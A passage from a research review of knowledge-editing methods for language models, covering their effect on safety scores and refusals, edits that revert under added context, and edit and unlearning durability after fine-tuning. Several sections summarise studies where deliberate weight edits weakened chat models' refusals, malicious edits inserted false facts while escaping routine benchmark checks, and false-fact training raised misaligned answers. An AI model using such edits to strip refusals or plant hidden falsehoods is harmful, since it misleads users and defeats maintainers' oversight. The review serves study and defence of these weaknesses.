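After 20 ROME edits, the drop in the TruthfulQA score was equivalent to nine of the 817 questions. After 50 edits the drop was larger, but ROME had also severely damaged the models' general knowledge. After 100, the models could answer almost no MMLU questions, yet both safety scores had recovered. Li and colleagues suggest that the recovery reflects severe disruption rather than better behaviour.

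The ToxiGen scores support this explanation. Many of the heavily edited models scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%. A broken model that gives every statement the same label would get one of these two scores, depending on the label. The unedited chat model scored 51.8%, so a model can improve its score by giving every statement the same label. On TruthfulQA, models that had lost all their measured general abilities still scored about 24%.

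After 100 MEMIT edits, the safety-tuned model's TruthfulQA score fell by 5.5 points, while its MMLU score barely changed. Lost safety tuning probably didn't cause the fall, because the base model had none to lose and fell by 6.0 points after the same edits. The cause was perhaps the 100 false statements that the edits inserted.

Li and colleagues describe a "muting effect" in which models produce empty or random text after 10,000 sequential edits. Such a model would get a perfect safety score on a test that counts only harmful replies, as happened with some detoxification edits.

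### Harmful replies after an edit in layer 1, 3 or 5

Deliberate weight edits can weaken a chat model's refusals. In the experiments that established this, the edits inserted harmful content, so the results cannot show what a neutral factual edit would do. One set of experiments also compared different layers and model sizes.

That set appears in Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (April 2025). Banerjee, Layek and colleagues first published the experiments in February 2024, in *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, so they concern models from 2023. The researchers made a single ROME edit in layer 5 and tested the models on harmful questions about seven technical topics, with answers either in ordinary text or in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. GPT-4 judged the replies and agreed with human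 judges on 97.5% of a sample.

Their headline result is a rise from 18.9% to 56.7% after one edit. Both figures are gaps between the rate of harmful replies for pseudocode and the rate for text. The first is an average over four unedited models, while the second matches the results for the edited Llama-2-7B alone. For Llama-2-7B, the gap fell from 58.5 points before the edit to 56.6 after it.

The next table compares each model with itself, averaging the rates of harmful replies over the seven topics.

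| Model | Text, before | Text, after | Pseudocode, before | Pseudocode, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 24.1% | 29.1% | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 9.7% | 30.4% | 47.1% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 66.0% | 32.4% | 63.2% | 89.5% |

(The thesis links to the base version of the 13B model, but the 2024 paper links to the chat version, which better fits the low rate before editing.)

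The edit made Llama-2-7B only slightly less safe. Llama-2-13B began with stronger refusals and lost far more of them. Banerjee describes the 13B model as generally more resilient, but this refers to how its replies varied between kinds of prompt after the edit, not to how much they changed from the unedited model's.

Mistral's result is harder to explain, because the edit halved its harmful text replies but raised its harmful pseudocode replies by 26 points. After editing, the three models' rates of harmful text replies were also within four points of each other on every topic, although they had differed widely before. Firm conclusions about model size would be unwise without a replication.

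To test whether the site of an edit matters, Banerjee edited layers 1, 3 and 5 of Llama-2-7B separately and counted harmful pseudocode replies. Edits in deeper layers produced fewer harmful replies about biotechnology, nuclear technology and social media, but more about cybersecurity and finance. All three layers are near the bottom of the 32-layer model, and Banerjee did not edit them together, so the experiment cannot show whether spreading an edit across layers would help.

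### What malicious edits do to other answers

Mao and colleagues' benchmark covers false facts, biased statements and unsafe moral judgements. It measures whether the edited model gives the answer the attacker wanted and how the edit affects its other answers, but it does not measure refusals.

Editing a false fact into a model only partly changes its reasoning. ROME inserted every new fact in the multi-hop test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, yet the share of multi-hop questions answered in line with the edits rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%. The share was 45.6% when the edits were real changes instead of invented ones. Mao and colleagues infer that models accept plausible updates more readily. A simpler possibility is that Llama-3 had already seen some of those changes in training, and the comparison lacks the pre-edit scores needed to rule this out.

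They also conclude that malicious edits are hard to notice because the model keeps its general ability. After ROME edits that inserted false facts, Llama-3's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score on a test of logical inference fell from 85.2% to 83.9%. But ROME also changed the answers to more than half of the unrelated prompts in the locality test. A maintainer who checked only the usual benchmarks could miss this damage, but would probably see it by comparing answers from before and after the edit.

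### How an edit could reach refusals

An edit might affect refusals by damaging the weights generally, by acting along a direction in the residual stream that is also involved in refusal, or by altering a fact or judgement on which a decision to refuse depends. Each mechanism should produce a different pattern of changes in refusals.

| Mechanism | Requests affected | General ability |
|---|---|---|
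| General damage | All topics | Falls |
| Shared direction | Many topics | May stay the same |
| Altered fact or judgement | Those related to the edit | Stays the same |

General damage best explains why every ability declines together after long sequences of ROME edits, when the weights have grown, but it does not explain the single-edit experiments. Llama-2-7B scored 45.2% on MMLU before Banerjee's edits and at least 44.7% after them. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found that a single edit to Llama-2-7B-chat sharply increased harmful replies on the edited topic in their own test set, but changed them little on other topics. General damage to refusals should have increased harmful replies on the other topics too.

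The second mechanism follows from ROME's formula, which changes the output for a key x by u(C⁻¹k)ᵀx. Suppose that the model tends to refuse when the residual stream points along a direction r. At the edited layer, the edit then changes the tendency to refuse by

(rᵀu) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀx).

The first factor measures how far the edit writes along the refusal direction, and the second measures how strongly the edit responds to the request. An edit affects refusals in this way only if neither factor is zero. In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, u is (0, 1.6) and C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1). If r is (0, 1), a request with the key (1, 0) shifts by 0.4 towards refusal, and one with the key (0, 1) shifts by 1.6. If r is (1, 0), neither request shifts. If the product of the two factors were negative, the edit would weaken refusals instead. Because the shift can go either way, a proper test has to include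 both harmful requests and harmless ones that the model might wrongly refuse.

The formula also suggests that MEMIT and AlphaEdit may leave a gap in protection, because both limit an edit's effect on keys sampled from Wikipedia, and harmful requests in a chat format may produce quite different keys. AlphaEdit is designed to write into directions that the sampled keys hardly use, which could include some that matter for recognising a harmful request. Adding keys from chat requests to the sample would be a simple precaution, similar to the extra keys that RETS uses to protect other subjects.

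There is little direct evidence for shared directions. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) changed only the style of two chat models, but the unsafe score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.05 to 0.07 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA scores fell by about 3.4 points on both models, and MMLU scores by less than 0.7. A shared direction would produce this pattern, but the increases in the unsafe score are small, and the edit was stylistic rather than factual.

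The third mechanism can operate without damaging refusal training. If an edit makes a model recall a poisonous mushroom as edible, the model may recommend eating it while still refusing any request it recognises as dangerous. Moral judgements can change in the same way. *CounterMoral* (2026) writes them in the same three-part format as facts. For example, one edit links "Confessing to a mistake" to "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found that edits to moral judgements or behaviour can shift a model's answers in other moral scenarios, for better or worse. This spread makes the third mechanism harder to distinguish from a shared direction.

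Hazra and colleagues' topic-specific results fit the third mechanism best, but their edits added harmful content about the topic as well as changing what the model recalled. Editing a neutral fact about the same subject at the same layer would show how much the harmful content mattered.

### When the old fact survives

An edit could also cause trouble by leaving the original fact partly in place. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent news facts, one at a time. The training text contained nothing overtly harmful. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to measure how strongly the model still represented the true fact.

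The more the true fact survived the edit, the more often the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, although a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern. For 11 of the 12 facts, training text that described a consistent world in which the false fact was true caused less misalignment than text written from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false.

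Locate-then-edit methods often leave a model in a similar state. For example, after an edit that changes Spain's capital to Hartford, the model can still retrieve Madrid from deeper layers when the question does not mention Spain. If the surviving fact causes the misalignment, edits that update every place where the model looks up a fact should be safer than edits that update only one.

That is a large assumption, because fine-tuning trains the model on many examples of asserting something false, which could teach it a general habit of dishonesty. ROME changes how one layer responds to one subject, without training the model on such examples. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT, and they measured misaligned answers rather than refusals.

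### Refusals after multi-layer edits

The main evaluations of MEMIT, AlphaEdit, BLUE, forward replay and DOW-KE measure edit success, specificity and, in some cases, general ability. They do not report how often edited models refuse harmful requests, comply with them or refuse harmless ones. Li and colleagues' tests of MEMIT and PMET come closest, but their safety scores have the problems described above.

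Spreading an edit over five layers would protect refusals only if those layers affect refusals in different ways. They may not, since Duan and colleagues found almost identical toxic directions in some neighbouring layers. If refusal directions are also this similar across layers, five small shifts along them could add up to the effect of one large shift.

Researchers could test this by inserting the same neutral facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a one-layer and a five-layer method, adjusting the strength so that both edits succeed equally often. They could compare each edited model with a copy whose weights were changed randomly by the same amount, to see how much of any effect comes from general damage. They would need to test both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and count empty or repetitive replies separately. They would also need to vary the number of edits,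 since a model that refuses normally after ten edits may not do so after a thousand.

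## Whether edits hold under new prompts and later fine-tuning

Most of the scores so far come from short prompts given to a model immediately after editing. In practice, prompts often come with other text, and developers may train the model again. Both can undo an edit. A changed prompt can bring back the old answer, while later training more often produces an answer that matches neither the old one nor the edit.

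### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit "superficial" if the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt but reverts to the old one when certain text is placed before that prompt. In their example, ROME changes Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer to "The President of the United States is" from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the same prompt, the edited model answers "Joe Biden" again.

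If f′ is the edited model, x the prompt, a the added text, o the old answer and o* the new one, an edit is superficial when

f′(x) = o* but f′(a + x) = o.

The researchers used three kinds of added text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question linking the subject to the old answer. The table shows how often the old answer returned in their CounterFact cases. All four methods had an efficacy above 94% on the plain prompts.

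| Model | Added text | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summary | 55.0% | 52.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Repetition | 61.7% | 40.2% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Question | 38.4% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Summary | 56.0% | 34.5% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Repetition | 52.6% | 30.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
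| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Question | 64.2% | 37.0% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Summary | 59.5% | 74.2% | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Repetition | 48.7% | 79.5% | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Question | 68.5% | 66.3% | 65.2% | 55.4% |

Xie and colleagues first tried the added text on models edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back, so these failure rates do not apply to edits in general. They did not use PMET or AlphaEdit to choose cases, so this selection does not easily explain the high rates for those two methods.

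Editing several layers did not reliably prevent edits from reverting. MEMIT's edits reverted less often than ROME's on the two smaller models, but much more often on the 14B model with two of the three kinds of text.

### Where the old answer returns

To find out which parts of the model were responsible for the edit failing, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with added text. They then repeated the plain run, but replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the run with added text. This resembles causal tracing, except that the substituted state comes from the prompt that makes the edit fail.

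The replacement lowered the probability of the new answer when made in the early layers at the subject's last token. It had a larger effect when made in the late layers at the final token, making the old answer more probable than the new one.

At first, the added text seems to weaken the edit without restoring the old fact. The researchers converted the states at the subject's last token into word probabilities and found that the added text made the new answer less probable in roughly layers 5–15 of Llama-3, though the new answer still ranked above the old one in those layers.

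The old answer enters later, through attention. At the final token, MLP outputs favoured the old answer less than their inputs did, while the outputs of some late attention modules favoured it much more. One such module was in layer 27 of Llama-3 edited with ROME. When the researchers set these modules' outputs to zero, transplanting the final token's state no longer put the old answer ahead.

They then switched off individual attention heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 10%. The table shows the average probabilities with the added text in place, before and after this change.

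| Model | Method | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

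The heads clearly contribute, but the old answer remained more probable than the new one in every row, so they are only part of the cause.

Singular value decomposition of each head's output matrix, which splits the head's output into a weighted sum of fixed directions, narrowed the source further. For one head in layer 27 of the ROME-edited Llama-3, the most influential 5% of directions were enough to place the old answer among the top five words in 64% of cases, and the new answer in 5%. Removing such directions from the selected heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%.

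Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. The heads may instead copy the old answer from the prompt, since the added text contains it. A head that repeats earlier words would favour "Apple" after ten repetitions of "Apple", regardless of what the model had stored about Tim Cook's employer. Repeating a third company's name would help distinguish the two explanations.

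A smaller test on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget a fact, is less open to this objection because the added text did not have to contain the answer. It covered 50 questions on unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Adversarial prompts brought back the forgotten answers with an average probability of 54.0%, and removing the most influential 10% of directions in the active heads reduced this to 29.0%. Most of those heads were again in the late layers.

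If late attention heads store part of a fact, an edit to early MLPs will leave that part in place, much as it leaves the second lookup in a multi-hop question unchanged. Xie and colleagues suggest editing the later attention layers as well, but have not tested this.

### Fine-tuning after editing

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can weaken an edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured this in 254 configurations in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*. They edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and checked the edits again.

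The next table shows zsRE efficacy before and after training on the commonsense questions with LoRA.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 99.1% → 88.8% | 99.3% → 84.7% |
| GPT-J | 1,000 | 99.1% → 84.5% | 99.3% → 84.7% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 96.6% → 66.5% | 89.8% → 50.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 80.0% → 58.4% | 97.2% → 67.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,000 | 77.9% → 43.5% | 93.1% → 54.5% |
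| GPT-2 XL | 10,000 | 62.6% → 20.3% | 62.3% → 25.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 86.0% → 76.3% | 93.3% → 58.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 51.4% → 46.5% | 93.2% → 50.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 48.6% → 48.6% | 84.3% → 46.0% |

Larger sets of edits usually lost more after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than MEMIT's. This is clear on Llama-2, where AlphaEdit's large lead disappeared after fine-tuning, but MEMIT lost more with 10,000 edits on GPT-2 XL.

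The kind of training also mattered, and its effect varied by model. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, reduced zsRE efficacy by an average of 4.5% of its earlier value on GPT-J, 35.4% on GPT-2 XL and 74.4% on Llama-2. On the instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoRA, a variant of LoRA, reduced efficacy after 1,000 MEND edits from 82.2% to 63.4%. Cheng and colleagues describe this model's results as similar to Llama-2's.

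Cheng and colleagues' headline figure is that 25.27% of AlphaEdit's successful zsRE edits on GPT-J failed after LoRA fine-tuning. The model had received 10,000 edits, and efficacy fell by 39.8 points. But some of the study's counts of lost edits do not fit its efficacy scores. For example, after 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, LoRA apparently reversed 22.4% of the successful edits, yet efficacy fell by only 4.8 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to failed edits that began to work after training, but only 0.9% of the edits had failed in this case, too few to make up the difference. The evidence that fine-tuning weakens edits is strong, but the exact share of edits lost is uncertain.

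The study did not vary the number of edited layers or include ROME, so it cannot show whether spreading an edit across more layers makes it last longer.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits might decay

AlphaEdit writes its changes into directions where ordinary keys have only small components. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes the edits vulnerable to later fine-tuning, because altering the weights in those directions barely affects the model's output on the training text and so barely changes the training loss.

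This explanation is incomplete. In plain gradient descent, each step changes W by a sum of terms proportional to gkᵀ, where k is a key from the training text and g is the gradient at the layer's output. If those keys have no component in AlphaEdit's directions, the step cannot change how W responds to inputs along those directions, so the edit should be relatively safe.

LoRA, by contrast, adds a product BA to W, where the matrix A normally starts with random values. As B changes during training, BA can begin to respond to directions that no training key used, so it can disturb the edit.

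Training can also damage an edit without changing the edited matrix, because changes to an earlier layer can alter the subject's key. In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, the edit responds to a key x in proportion to (0.25, 1)·x / 1.25. The edited key (1, 1) gets the full change. If training moved that key to (1, 0.5), it would get only 60% of the change, while at (0.5, 1) it would get 90%. The edit depends most on the subject's unusual features, so a shift in those features weakens it most.

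### Freezing the edited layers

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in its original training. They removed text related to either group from the fine-tuning data, so that the data would not directly contradict or reinforce those facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions with answers, and Llama-3-8B, a base model, only on instructions with answers.

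The Llama-3 results are below. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a separate network to compute the weight changes.

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Original facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The original facts were more stable than this table suggests, because retention had already dropped to about 80% before the later training began. ROME's edits on GPT-2 XL survived best when the later training used factual statements in the same format as the edits, and they survived poorly with the other three kinds of data.

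MEMIT retained fewer edits than ROME on GPT-2 XL. However, Wen and Zhang inserted ten facts at a time with MEMIT and only one with ROME, so the difference may come from the number of facts rather than the number of layers.

They then tried to protect single-layer edits in GPT-2 XL by restricting which layers they fine-tuned. With the edit in layer 1, fine-tuning only the layers after a cutoff helped, and later cutoffs helped more. With the cutoff at layer 40 of 48, edited facts lasted about as well as original ones. In a second test, they placed the edit in layer 10 and fine-tuned five consecutive layers at a time. Retention was worst when the five layers were centred on layer 10 and better when they were farther away.

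Training fewer layers protects the edits, but it took longer to reach the same result, and it limits what else the model can learn. This approach would also be hard to use if edits occupied many different layers.

### An apparent conflict between the two studies

Cheng and colleagues seem to contradict this finding. They edited Llama-2-7B with AlphaEdit and report that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer. But their all-layer figures in this comparison, 98.0% and 90.6%, are identical to their main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. Their main results for Llama-2 are much lower.

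| Layers trained in Llama-2-7B | Efficacy, 100 edits | Efficacy, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| All, as given in the comparison | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All, from Llama-2's main DoRA results | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Unedited layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% |

If someone copied the wrong model's figures into the comparison, correcting them would reverse the surprising result. Training the unedited layers would preserve slightly more edits than training all layers, which agrees with Wen and Zhang. Using Llama-2's LoRA results instead of its DoRA results leads to the same conclusion.

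Freezing the edited layers still gave poor protection in Llama-2, where efficacy fell by 24 points with 100 edits and almost 40 with 1,000. The likely reason is that training all the unedited layers included those before the edit, which could change the subject's key even though the edited matrices stayed the same. In Wen and Zhang's first test, the key could not change because they trained only layers well above the edit and froze everything before it. One could test this explanation directly by training only the layers before the edit in one copy of the model and only those after it in another.

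### A lost edit does not always restore the old fact

Wen and Zhang also tracked which words replaced the edited answers. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", with a probability of 99.2%. Fine-tuning on web text soon reduced that probability, but "Microsoft" did not return to the top three. By the end of fine-tuning, the most likely answer was "Intel", at 24.7%.

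This was the usual pattern across their 50 edited facts. Cheng and colleagues also saw it, in an edit that changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London".

Wen and Zhang infer that ROME erases the old knowledge effectively. The experiments on superficial editing make this doubtful, since the old answer can be improbable on the plain prompt and still return in another context. A better reading is that the edit disrupts the old path from subject to answer, and later training weakens the edit without repairing that path. The model can still identify the kind of answer required, such as a company or a city, so it outputs a common one.

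### Safety tuning as the later training

Neither study tests the effect of later safety tuning on its own. The closest result comes from Wen and Zhang, who instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B after editing it with ROME and found that most of the edits were gone. They did not measure refusals or compare instruction data with and without refusal examples. The results on superficial editing all come from instruction-tuned models, but those models were tuned before they were edited.

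A developer who edits a chat model and later updates its safety training has little evidence about whether the edits will survive. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits lasted best when the new data resembled the prompts used for editing. Conversations about harmful requests are very different from short factual statements, so the risk of losing edits may be high. The simplest precaution is to repeat the efficacy and specificity tests after every round of training.

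### Comparing sites by how long forgetting lasts

Unlearning research tests more directly whether the choice of site affects durability. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared sites in three base models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained either the MLPs that look up a fact and add it to the model's representation of the subject, sites chosen by causal tracing, or the whole model. They used the same fine-tuning method throughout and gave the lookup and tracing versions the same number of trainable parameters.

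The main experiment edited which sports the model associates with 16 or 64 athletes. All the edited versions learned the new answers in the original prompt format, but only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other edits did.

Edits to the lookup MLPs also held up better under later training. Models edited at those sites regained about 20% of the suppressed knowledge, compared with up to 63% for models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing. This may be because edits at the traced sites left more of the original knowledge in the early layers. Linear probes on those layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly, but they were much less accurate after edits to the lookup MLPs.

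The durability result comes from the sports facts, which have only three possible answers. The same test could not distinguish the sites with CounterFact, because none of the edited models regained much of what they had lost. Still, the experiment adds to Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing poorly predicts edit success. Edits at many sites may produce a new answer, but only some edits also remove the information behind the old one.

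In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence. They put facts about fictional authors into a randomly chosen 10% of the down-projection columns of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, then tried to remove the facts by training either those columns or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across four unlearning methods, training the columns that held the facts gave no significant advantage in balancing forgetting and retention. With one method on Llama, for example, those columns scored 0.619 and the random ones 0.625.

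Lee and colleagues tested the models straight after unlearning, so their result does not rule out a difference in durability. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined that question by placing the personal details of invented people in known weights of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They measured precision as the probability that a method changes a randomly chosen weight that holds the target information more than it changes a randomly chosen weight that does not, so chance is 0.5. On the 1B model's email addresses, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, and a method that received the correct locations scored 0.915.

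The method given the correct locations also suppressed email addresses most lastingly. After later training, much of the information returned in models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, another method that selects its sites. Suppression with SimNPO, which trains the whole model, lasted better, and for numerical details such as phone numbers it lasted as well as with the method given the correct locations.

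This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the site, because the informed method also used a different training objective. Running that objective on the whole model, and on the wrong weights, would show how much the site contributed. AlphaEdit was at a particular disadvantage because it changes only certain down-projections, while Boglioni and colleagues had spread the information across nearly the whole network.

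Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a compatible result without choosing the storage sites themselves. They identified weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Removing the vectors directly made the models forget the concepts and made adversarial prompts less effective.

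### Which sites, and how many

Durable forgetting may require editing different sites for different facts. *TULIP* (2026) separates the layers that form an answer from those that read it out, and finds that the boundary between them varies widely across inputs. A model that never learned a fact can perform the readout equally well once it receives the right internal state. Changing only the readout layers would therefore leave the fact in place and damage computation that other facts also use.

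There is less evidence on how many sites to change. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports experiments on removing hazardous knowledge from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Phi-4-mini-instruct. The most influential 20% of modules accounted for 47–58% of the total causal effect, and editing more modules added little forgetting. The rest of the effect was spread over many modules, so editing even a well-chosen small set would leave some of the modules that support the knowledge unchanged.

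*CAUSE* (2026) compares concentrated and distributed edits more directly, in models that handle both images and text. It finds that, with similar numbers of trainable parameters, spreading an edit over selected middle-to-late layers gives a good balance between suppressing facts and retaining other knowledge. The comparison doesn't measure how long the suppression lasts, so it remains unclear whether editing more layers makes forgetting more durable.
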